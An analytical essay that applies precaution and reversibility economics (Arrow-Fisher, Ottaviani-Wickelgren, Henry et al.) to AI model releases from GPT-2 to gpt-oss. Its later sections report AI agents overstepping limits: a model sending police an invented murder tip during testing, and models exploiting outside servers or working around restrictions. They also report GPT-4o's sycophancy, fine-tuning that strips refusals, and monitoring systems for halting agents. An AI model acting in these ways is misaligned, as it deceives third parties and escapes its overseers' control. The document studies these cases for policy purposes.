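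In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein kept a role for precaution by proposing two narrower principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In the two-period example, the planner buys this option by waiting and giving up the first-period gain of 1.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave three reasons for the principle that regulators should take special care against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown. None of these reasons depends on learning more later, so the principle needs a defence separate from quasi-option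 value.

The option argument therefore supports only a limited form of the precautionary principle. It justifies delaying an act that would be hard to undo if useful information will arrive in the meantime and waiting does less lasting harm than it is likely to prevent. It does not justify a permanent ban or a rule that the developer must prove an activity safe. It also does not create a presumption in favour of costly and irreversible measures, even those meant to protect the environment.

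People who call a loss irreversible sometimes have another reason for caution in mind. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the idea that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are unique and irreplaceable. A species' uniqueness is a reason to value it more highly, whether or not anyone expects new information.

### When nobody knows the odds

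These calculations assume that the planner can attach a probability to each outcome. When the evidence is too thin for that, economists call the situation *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty. Henry and Henry argued that the precautionary principle is really about ambiguity. Its early versions dealt with a lack of conclusive evidence, which Gollier and colleagues had replaced with known probabilities that change as new information arrives. On Henry and Henry's view, precaution makes sense even for a single decision with no later period.

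They gave an example in which two scientific theories both fit the evidence. The four possible outcomes are a catastrophe, a bad result, a good result and a windfall, and an investment pays −110, −10, +10 and +110 respectively. Under one theory, their probabilities are 1, 49, 45 and 5 per cent, and the investment is worth +4 on average. Under the other, they are 5, 45, 49 and 1 per cent, and it is worth −4. Both theories give a 50 per cent chance of one of the two worse outcomes, but they give different probabilities of catastrophe, and whether the investment's average value is positive or negative depends on that difference.

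Henry and Henry defined a non-precautionary planner as one who considers only acts whose consequences science can describe with definite probabilities. Such a planner would ignore a switch from coal to natural gas because nobody could yet give the odds that it would prevent serious damage. They proved that this way of deciding is not the best for a wide class of preferences. Their result closely matches the wording of Principle 15, since it is an argument against excluding a measure from consideration merely because the evidence for it is incomplete. The result doesn't establish that the planner should adopt the measure once she has considered it.

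A stronger conclusion requires an assumption about how much people dislike ambiguity. One common rule is to judge each course of action by the least favourable probabilities that the evidence allows. Suppose that in the two-period example, the chance of the good result could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and no new information will arrive. Going ahead is worth 1 at the midpoint of 0.4 and −1 at 0.2, so a planner who used the midpoint would accept the project, while one who followed the cautious rule would reject it. The rejection has nothing to do with quasi-option value, because the planner has no prospect of learning.

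The cautious rule can also favour going ahead with a project. If the planner knows the odds for the project but not the odds that doing nothing will lead to disaster, using the least favourable probabilities counts against doing nothing. In climate policy, nobody knows the exact odds of severe warming, and the benefits of an untried technology for preventing it may be just as hard to estimate.

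## Approving beforehand or withdrawing afterwards: models since 2018

The planners in the previous sections mostly choose between acting and waiting. A regulator of mergers, medicines or aircraft can also let something go ahead, watch what happens, and stop it if it turns out badly. This makes sense only if stopping it later does not cost too much. Recent models include that cost as a variable, which makes it possible to calculate the level above which the regulator should refuse permission at the start.

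### A price for undoing

In 2014, American and European regulators approved Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. Six years later, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, begin with this case and model the choice the regulators faced.

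In their model, a regulator first allows or blocks an activity. If the regulator allows it and the firm goes ahead, everyone learns its effect on society, θ, during the first period. The regulator then either lets the activity continue or orders the firm to undo it at a reversal cost of k. The second period counts n times as much as the first, so an activity that continues has a further effect of nθ. The regulator orders a reversal only if the future harm exceeds k. A mildly harmful activity can therefore continue. If θ is −2, n is 2 and k is 5, undoing the activity would avoid a loss of 4 but cost 5.

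Allowing the activity is worth

E[θ] + E[max{nθ, −k}],

and blocking it is worth zero. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's first proposition follows from comparing the two. If the firm wants to go ahead, the regulator should block the activity beforehand only if its expected effect is negative and k is above a certain threshold.

Suppose the effect is +3 or −4 with equal chance, and n is 2. Allowing the activity is then worth

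−½ + ½ × 6 − ½ × k = 2.5 − k/2.

The activity does harm on average, and a regulator who could never revisit the decision should block it, because it would be worth −1.5 over the two periods. If the cost of undoing the activity, k, is below 5, the regulator should allow it and see what happens. If k is between 5 and 8, the regulator should block the activity, even though it would undo a harmful one that it had already allowed. If k is above 8, the regulator would never undo the activity, so allowing it is worth −1.5 however high k is.

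The threshold rises if the second period matters more, because the regulator has longer to benefit from what it has learned. In the example, increasing n from 2 to 3 raises the threshold to 8. If n is less than one third, most of the harm happens before the regulator can react, so it should block the activity even if undoing it is free.

The threshold also rises with uncertainty. If the possible effects are +5 and −6, the average is still −½, but the threshold rises from 5 to 9. In the 1974 models, uncertainty about an irreversible act was a reason to wait, and Arrow and Fisher assumed that decision-makers learn by waiting. Ottaviani and Wickelgren instead assume learning by doing. Nobody learns anything about an activity the regulator has blocked, so uncertainty is a reason to let it go ahead.

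The following table applies both assumptions to this activity and to the two-period example, in which the planner can now undo the project for k and avoid the loss of 4.

| Effect | News comes only from going ahead | News comes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| +3 or −4 in each period, second period counts double | Go ahead if k is below 5 | Wait, whatever k is |
| 1 now, then +6 or −4 | Go ahead, whatever k is | Go ahead if k is below 2 |

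In the first row, waiting for news is worth 3, while going ahead is worth at most 2.5, even with free reversal, because the first period brings a loss on average. In the second row, as in the earlier discussion of learning by doing, going ahead is better than waiting without news, even if the planner can never undo the project.

Bocconi University's *When to Step in*, a summary of the research for general readers, recommends favouring checks beforehand in digital markets because both uncertainty and reversal costs are high there. In the model, only the high reversal costs support this advice. Ottaviani and Wickelgren themselves argue that regulators have learned from past mergers in these markets. To the extent that this has reduced their uncertainty about new ones, more checking beforehand may be sensible.

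### How the threat of reversal changes what firms do

So far the firm has gone ahead whenever the regulator allowed it. But a firm that may have to undo its project at its own expense may decide not to start it.

Suppose a project's effect on society is +5 or −3 with equal chance, the second period again counts double, and reversal costs 5. The firm earns 1 in the first period and, if the project continues, 2 in the second, whether or not the project is harmful. With later review, the project is worth 1 + 5 − 2.5 = 3.5 to society but 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 to the firm, so the firm never proposes it. If the regulator could promise not to review the project, the firm would expect to earn 3 and go ahead, and society would gain 3 on average.

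Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that review can deter a good project only if the firm gains less than society from the projects that survive review. The best remedy is to compensate the firm. In the example, paying it slightly more than 1 whenever the regulator orders a reversal would be enough, and the regulator could still stop harmful projects. If compensation is impossible, the regulator may do better by promising not to review the project or to reverse only the worst ones. The second promise is harder to enforce because outsiders can see whether a regulator has reversed an approved project but not which standard it applied.

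Later review can also improve a firm's behaviour. Suppose only the merged company knows how much the merger has lowered its costs. A company with large savings will charge low prices, and one with smaller savings may do the same to persuade the regulator that the merger was good. This works if mergers that are better for society are also more profitable. If harmful mergers are more profitable instead, the companies with the most harmful ones have the most to gain from imitating the others, and the regulator can learn nothing from low prices.

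A firm may also make its project harder to undo. In the earlier example, the activity has an effect of +3 or −4. If the reversal cost, k, is 2 and the firm again earns 1 in the first period and 2 in the second, the firm expects 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and society expects 1.5. If the firm can raise k above 8, the regulator will let even a harmful activity continue. The firm then earns 3 and society loses 1.5 on average, so the firm would pay up to 2 for the change. Raising k only to 5 would hurt the firm, because a reversal would cost it more and be just as likely.

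Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that, when the possible effects form a continuous range, the firm will choose a higher k than is best for society. They suggest that Facebook may have done this when it began integrating its technical platform with WhatsApp's. An outage in October 2021 took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together. A regulator who expects a firm to raise k should base its first decision on the higher k, or make approval conditional on keeping the activity reversible.

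Firms also have a reason to exaggerate k. Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti's review of past company breakups, several of which led to lower prices and more innovation.

### Testing before release and watching afterwards

In this model the regulator learns everything at once, and only after the activity has started. Real evidence usually builds up over time, and some of it comes from tests before release. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, combined the two sources. (The first of these authors is Emeric Henry, not the Claude Henry of 1974.)

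The planner starts with an estimate of the probability that a product is safe. Testing costs money, and each result raises or lowers the estimate. The planner abandons the product if the estimate falls to a lower limit and releases it if the estimate reaches an upper limit. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, perhaps at a different rate, and the planner withdraws the product if the estimate falls to a third limit.

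The withdrawal limit is lower than the release limit, so a planner may be right to keep a product on the market even when the evidence would not have justified releasing it. She can learn more before release without exposing anyone to the product, but after release she can do so only by keeping it on sale.

In a 2018 version of the paper, Henry and colleagues added a fixed withdrawal cost, K. Let g be the yearly benefit of a safe product, ℓ the yearly loss from a harmful one, and r the interest rate. Their solution is to withdraw the product when the odds that it is safe fall to

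a × (ℓ − rK) / (g + rK),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as evidence arrives faster.

Suppose that g and ℓ are equal, r is 5 per cent and a is 0.2. If withdrawal is free, the planner should withdraw the product when the chance that it is safe falls to one in six (odds of 0.2). A planner who expected no more evidence would withdraw it when the chance fell to one in two. If withdrawal costs as much as ten years of harm, the planner should wait until the chance falls to one in sixteen. If it costs as much as twenty years of harm or more, she should never withdraw the product.

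Henry and colleagues prove that as the cost of withdrawal, K, rises, a planner should demand stronger evidence before release and give up on doubtful products sooner. Once K is so high that she would never withdraw a product, she must decide how long to keep testing before an irreversible decision, a problem the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1945. Testing before release is still useful when withdrawal is free, because a harmful product does damage until enough evidence has accumulated to withdraw it.

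### Liability, withdrawal orders and authorisation

A private firm that earns the same from a harmful product as from a safe one will not follow the planner's limits. Without regulation, it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies: liability, which makes the firm pay for harm; an order to withdraw the product after enough bad news; and authorisation, in which a regulator controls both release and withdrawal.

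How well liability works depends on how much of the product's benefit goes to the firm. Suppose a safe product is worth 10 a year to society, a harmful one costs society 10 a year, and the firm earns 4 a year from either. If the firm were charged 14 a year for a harmful product, its net loss would be 10, the same as society's. But it would receive only 4 of the 10 from a safe product, so it would be too cautious. With a at 0.2, it would withdraw the product when the chance of safety fell to one in three, although the best threshold for society is one in six.

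A charge of 8 would correct this, because the firm would gain 4 from a safe product and lose 4 from a harmful one. It would then withdraw at the right time. But its gains and losses would be only 40 per cent of society's while it still paid the full cost of testing, so it would test too little before abandoning some products and releasing others. Henry and colleagues find that full liability works perfectly only if the firm receives the whole benefit, and that the best charge is always lower if some of the benefit goes to others.

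A withdrawal order can take the product off the market at the same point as liability would, without charging the firm for harm. The firm therefore expects more profit from a successful test and is slower to give up on a doubtful product. But if testing is cheap, the firm will also release the product on weaker evidence than it would under liability.

Under authorisation, the firm decides only how long to keep testing before it gives up. Henry and colleagues find that liability is better than authorisation if the firm receives most of the benefit, and worse if it receives little. A regulator who can use both should do so if the benefit to others is fairly small. Approval and withdrawal can then follow the planner's limits, and liability stops the firm from spending too long testing products that are unlikely to be safe. If the benefit to others is large, the main problem is that the firm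 has too little reason to test. The regulator should then drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than the planner would.

Henry and colleagues argue that this matches existing practice. Most consumer goods need no approval, and their makers are liable for harm. New drugs, which bring large benefits to others, take an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States, and lawsuits over approved drugs are rare. Aircraft fall in between. The Boeing 737 MAX received certification from the US Federal Aviation Administration 394 days after its first flight, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

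The three industries match the model only loosely. Henry and colleagues rank them by their own judgement of the benefit to others, and twelve years of testing does not look lenient. They suggest that public research subsidies allow drug regulators to be stricter. The existence of lenient regulation also does not show that it works well. The US government grounded the 737 MAX after fatal crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The argument for leniency also assumes that the regulator cannot pay for tests. If it could subsidise them freely, it could keep the stricter standards and still get enough testing.

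### Who looks for the harm

Henry and colleagues assume that firms do the testing before release and that everyone sees the results. In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus ask whether firms would look for harm at all if a regulator could do it later. One of their examples is OpenAI, which promised 20 per cent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team.

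Figueroa and colleagues model a firm that divides fixed resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. The more it spends on investigation, the less likely it is to develop the product successfully. The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market. Whichever of the two can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues think the regulator can do so more cheaply for aircraft, where development needs a lot of capital and specialised staff, and experts already know how to test for safety. For digital platforms, they think the firm can.

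The regulator can fine the firm if somebody proves harm, and may be able to ban the product without proof. The regulator tends to be too cautious because it cares about consumers but not about the firm's profit. A government can correct this by setting the right fines, investigation budget and rules on bans, but Figueroa and colleagues prove that the firm will then not investigate at all.

Suppose that, apart from any harm, a product is worth 1 to its maker and 1 to consumers. If the expected harm is 1.5, the product should stay on the market unless somebody proves that the harm exceeds 2. The firm keeps its profit if nobody finds anything, so evidence can only lead to a fine or a ban. If the expected harm is 2.5, the regulator should ban the product unless somebody shows that the harm is less than 2. The regulator ignores the firm's profit, so it will investigate too little unless a fine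 transfers all of that profit to consumers. With such a fine, the firm earns nothing whether or not it produces the evidence, so it has no reason to investigate even though evidence could prevent the ban.

The government can make the firm investigate only by accepting worse decisions from the regulator. It can allow bans without proof and keep fines low enough that the firm profits from showing that its product is acceptable. In numerical examples with the same two values of 1, this was worth doing when the expected harm was 1.65, but not when it was 1.49. At 1.49, the firm would ideally have spent 40 per cent of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules it spent nothing. If the expected harm is less than the value to consumers, no combination of these tools will make the firm investigate.

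These results assume that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates and that a successful ban leaves no further costs, so evidence is just as useful after release as before. If nobody can withdraw the product, evidence that arrives after release cannot prevent the harm. Either the firm has to investigate before release, or the regulator needs access to the product by then.

### The remaining loss

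Reversal costs, delays in noticing harm and the quality of tests each affect the choice between seeking assurance beforehand and reacting afterwards. The following illustrative rule combines them and does not appear in any of these papers.

As shown earlier, the planner in the two-period example should go ahead and react if reversal costs less than 2. That threshold assumes that she always notices harm in time to prevent the loss, and that waiting always reveals it. To relax both assumptions, let

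- p be the chance that the release is harmful,
- L the loss if a harmful release stays in place,
- q the chance that somebody notices the harm in time to act,
- c the total cost if they do, including the harm already done and the cost of reversal,
- s the chance that testing first would catch a harmful release, and
- B the benefit lost by testing first.

A harmful release costs c if somebody notices in time and L otherwise. The *remaining loss* is the average of the two:

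R = qc + (1 − q)L = L − q(L − c).

If the developer releases the system immediately, the expected loss is pR. If it tests first, it gives up B, but it suffers the remaining loss only when the system is harmful and the test misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − s). Testing therefore saves p × s × R on average, and the developer should test first if

p × s × R > B.

In the two-period example, p is 0.5, L is 4 and B is 1, so testing first is worthwhile if s is greater than 2/R. The table gives this threshold for five hypothetical releases.

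| Release | q | c | R | Test first if it would catch more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it or limit the harm | 0 | – | 4 | 50% of harmful releases |
| Usually noticed, but late | 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 | 62.5% |
| Noticed early half of the time | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Always noticed, costly to undo | 1 | 2 | 2 | Never worthwhile |
| Usually noticed early | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | Never worthwhile |

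A remaining loss of 2 or less never justifies the delay in this example, because even a perfect test would save no more than 1. The second and last releases have the same chance of detection, but most of the damage from the second happens before anyone can stop it. Being able to switch a system off is therefore not enough to make its remaining loss small.

Noticing harm in time matters more as the possible loss grows. If L were 100 instead of 4 and the other numbers stayed the same, R would fall to 2 only if people noticed at least 98 per cent of harmful releases in time, even if noticing them reduced the loss to zero. When L is large enough, the few harmful releases that nobody notices in time account for almost all of the remaining loss.

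The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose that a test wrongly stops a safe release with probability f, and that the release would have brought a later gain of G. Testing first is then worthwhile only if

p × s × R > B + (1 − p) × f × G.

In the two-period example, G is 6. For an irreversible release, a test that is right eight times in ten has an s of 0.8 and an f of 0.2, and both sides equal 1.6. The forecasts in the discussion of Henry's 1974 paper break even at the same accuracy. Without false alarms, a test that caught just over half of harmful releases would be good enough.

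The rule also allows only for a full test or none, although a developer can often run a short test first. Suppose that R is 2, so a full test is never worthwhile, but a quarter of the delay would catch 40 per cent of harmful releases. The short test saves 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 and costs 0.25, so the developer should run it. The developer should continue testing only while each further stage saves more than it costs. Later stages are worth less because a system that has passed the early ones is less likely to be harmful.

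Finally, some harms appear only when people use the system. Testing beforehand cannot catch them, so s is zero and under the rule the developer should never test. The developer must then choose between releasing the system and never releasing it. Release is better if (1 − p) × G exceeds p × R, where G is now the whole gain from a safe release. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model with effects of +3 or −4, G is 9 and R is 4 + k, which gives the threshold of 5 again. A limited trial may be better than either choice if it reveals the harm while few people are exposed to it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and such a trial, then use the results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it.

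## How far AI releases have been reversible, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI ran a trial of roughly this kind in 2019, except that it could not withdraw anything it had released. It worried that people would use GPT-2, its language model that continues text a user gives it, to mass-produce spam and propaganda. In February it published the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the larger ones. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

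### Publishing in stages

Each stage of GPT-2's release in 2019 was irreversible, but OpenAI could still decide whether to go on to the next. Between stages, it learned by waiting, while four research organizations studied the unreleased full model, and by releasing, as people used the smaller versions. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to publish the largest one, but it did not say how much misuse that would take.

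The evidence favoured releasing the largest version of GPT-2. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason for release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could *fine-tune* the model (train it further on selected text) to write propaganda, but after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

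The value of this finding depends on whether anyone would have noticed misuse. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. If one text in a hundred is machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both human and machine text, only about one in six of the texts it flags will be machine-written. In August, OpenAI had said that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, and in November it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

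Holding back the largest model also protected the public less as time passed. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding, so the delay still had some effect. But OpenAI no longer controlled how long that effect would last.

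### Weights that leaked

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, giving the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recover those that people had already downloaded.

Everyone concerned noticed the LLaMA leak within days, but this made almost no difference. Under the remaining-loss rule, the chance of noticing in time is close to zero if nobody can do anything afterwards. The case also shows that a developer's intention does not determine how reversible a release is, because once outsiders hold the weights, the developer depends on the discretion and computer security of every one of them. A hosted model carries a smaller version of the same risk, since a thief who copied its weights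 from the developer's servers would make its release as irreversible as LLaMA's.

### Testing what cannot be recalled

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of more capable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one fills about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end processor, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so both are easy to copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and OpenAI could neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

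Most open-weight developers had reported how often their models refused harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that tests only the version it is about to publish will miss this danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

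OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats. The modified model stayed below it. It scored lower than o3, a hosted OpenAI model also rated below the threshold, on all but one of the company's biology tests, where it was one point ahead. Training in computer security barely helped. In exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network, every model failed completely unless it received hints. (These scores describe models of August 2025, and later models are far more capable.)

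Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these matched or nearly matched the published gpt-oss. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

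Wallace and colleagues explained that they gave more weight than before to the comparison with existing models because useful remedies were lacking after release. Irreversibility is a reason to test harder before release, but it is less clear why it should favour measuring the harm a model adds instead of the total harm. They also warned that developers must consider both.

The tests have errors in both directions. The researchers gave the rival models no malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Anyone with a copy can also try again with the methods of 2027 or 2030, long after OpenAI stopped testing. Applying the remaining-loss rule requires knowing what share of dangerous models such tests would catch, but nobody has measured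 this, and one release that passed isn't enough to estimate it.

### An update withdrawn in four days

The clearest reversal on record involved a hosted model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more eager to please, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Users complained, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users would follow within hours.

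Three things made this reversal easy. The fault showed in ordinary conversations, so millions of users were in effect testing for it. OpenAI had kept the earlier version and only had to restore it. The update was also only three days old, so few people could have come to depend on it.

Some of OpenAI's testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Although the release was reversed quickly, acting on the testers' doubts beforehand would have delayed it only briefly.

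Restoring the old version on 29 April did not undo the replies people had already read, or help anyone who had acted on bad advice on the 26th. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful ideas, and OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice, so the harm that remained after the rollback is unknown.

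### The cost of taking a model away

Four months later, OpenAI learned that withdrawing a model can also be a mistake. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had grown attached to its style. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

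The earlier sections treated the cost of reversal as falling on the firm or the regulator. Here it fell mostly on users, and OpenAI seems to have underestimated it. The two GPT-4o cases suggest that this cost grows with time in use. Users gladly gave up a three-day-old update but objected to losing a model they had used for over a year. The comparison is rough, because users disliked the April update from the start and there was no urgent safety reason for the August removal. If the pattern holds, a developer that expects to learn about harm slowly should also expect the cost of withdrawal to rise while it learns.

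If a model does harm by encouraging people to rely on it too much, the users it has harmed most may also be the most attached to it, and may protest most when the developer withdraws it. The developer would then find the release hardest to reverse when withdrawing it would do the most good.

OpenAI could correct its mistake of switching off GPT-4o because it still had the model on its own servers. Switching off a hosted model is reversible, as is leaving the valley undeveloped.

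### Harm that nobody sees

OpenAI's users noticed flattery within three days because it was in the replies they were reading. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by itself on websites and other computer systems, can do harm in places its developer isn't monitoring and where nobody else expects it.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking the public for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form with an invented claim to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia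 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on the company's own report.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them nine days later. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

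Anthropic described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with others in which its models had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach paid data. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

The tip did little harm only because it went to spam. If a detective had acted on it, an innocent person might have faced questioning, and Anthropic could not have undone that by stopping the model. The test had presumably ended weeks before anybody read the log.

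OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. OpenAI also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, that month. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), explains how the system works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under test. If it finds a problem, it can send the job's identifier to Control Room, and the servers then refuse the job's next request for output. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers store permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room itself fails, the servers refuse all such requests until it is working.

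The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. The full delay starts at the first harmful act and includes the time taken to notice it and decide what to do. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which an alert came within minutes, but OpenAI staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. Control Room would have removed most of that delay. It would not have shortened the 72 days in Anthropic's case, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

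Some actions also finish before anyone can order a halt. An agent can submit a form in a second or two, so an effective control has to block the submission beforehand.

Both companies' figures come from research and testing. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs. OpenAI has separate ways to take public services offline, but it gives no comparable time for them. Customers give released agents far more varied tasks than developers do in tests, and developers may see less of what those agents do. A developer could therefore take longer than 72 days to notice harm from a released agent, although the people affected may also complain sooner than the Philadelphia police could.

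### What remains after the switch is off

Withdrawing a hosted model leaves its past output in place, such as code companies have installed, articles people have published and advice officials have based decisions on. This output is hard to find later if nobody marked it as the model's work.

Some of a hosted model's abilities may also survive after its developer shuts it down. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University paid less than $500 to have one of OpenAI's hosted models write 52,000 examples of following instructions. They trained the smallest LLaMA model on these examples so that it would follow instructions too, and called the result Alpaca. They soon took down their public demonstration, but they had already published the examples and the training code. OpenAI shut down the model that wrote the examples in January 2024, but anyone can still train a new model on them.

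Hosted release is less reversible than it looks because others can train a copy on the model's answers, although the copy can be much weaker than the original and learns mainly what the copier thought to ask about. The developer can limit such copying by watching for customers who request answers in bulk, but answers already given out are as hard to recall as released weights.

### The power to order a recall

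A developer may not want to withdraw a model that is harming other people. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request, where necessary and appropriate, that a provider restrict the availability of a *general-purpose* model (one that can perform many different tasks), withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

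If the European Commission orders a reversal, the provider of a hosted model can comply by cutting off users in the European Union. In terms of Ottaviani and Wickelgren's merger model, the Commission is a regulator that can order a reversal at moderate cost.

With open weights, the same order achieves much less. The provider can take down its own download page and ask other websites to remove theirs. This makes the model harder to find and may deter law-abiding businesses from using it. But the provider can't recall copies that other people already hold, even if it is fined. People who mean harm are also the least likely to delete their copies voluntarily.

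Europe's stronger protection against a dangerous open-weight model is therefore the part of the Act that applies earlier. It requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, to test them and reduce the risks, even if they publish the weights.

### The case for open weights

For many users, permanence is the main attraction of open weights, though the argument so far has counted it only as a drawback. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-4o from its users in August 2025 if they had held their own copies. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss suggests that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost limit what clinics can use. In the two-period example,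 the gain of 6 is as permanent as the loss of 4. The gain from a hosted model is less secure, since the developer may raise the price or withdraw the model for commercial reasons.

Supporters of open weights also argue that a release should be judged only by the harm it adds. If an attacker can already download a model that is nearly as good, withholding the new one prevents little. The remaining-loss rule supports this argument. Suppose that, in the two-period example, models already in circulation would probably cause half of the possible loss of 4 anyway. The new release then adds at most 2, and even a perfect test is not worth the delay. GPT-2 is a modest example, since others had replicated it before OpenAI released the largest version.

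The same reasoning can instead favor testing first when the possible loss is very large. If the loss is 100 and existing models account for nine tenths of it, the new release still adds 10. Testing is then worthwhile if it would catch more than a fifth of harmful releases.

Wallace and colleagues pointed out another weakness in their own method of comparing each model only with its predecessors. A series of releases can bring open models to a dangerous level of capability without any single large step. If each new model is 5 per cent more capable than the best one already available, fifteen releases will double the level, yet every developer could truthfully report that its own model added little. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer that looks only at the immediate difference leaves out some of the harm its model makes possible.

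The last argument for open weights is that defences outside the model can still prevent harm. An attacker who has a dangerous model still needs materials, access and an unprepared victim. People can patch software, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and filter out fake messages, and these measures work against every model, including ones that no regulator knows about. In one small example, a spam filter stopped the false tip in Philadelphia after the developer's monitoring had failed to. Publishing a model can also help defenders. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 partly to help researchers detect its output.

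Such defences can bring the remaining loss from an open-weight release, as used in the rule, below the full 4. If people notice the harm in time in two cases out of five, and their defences then reduce the loss to 2.5, the remaining loss averages 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. But defences only help once they are in place, and some take years to build. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold, and called for investment in society's resilience and in ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

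Outside defences reduce the harm from both hosted and open models, so they do not remove the difference in reversibility between them. The argument that a release adds little risk is stronger. Where it holds, reversibility matters little because there is little harm to reverse. Developers or evaluators have to establish this for each model with tests like those on gpt-oss, and the argument will be weakest for an open model that is clearly ahead of all the others.

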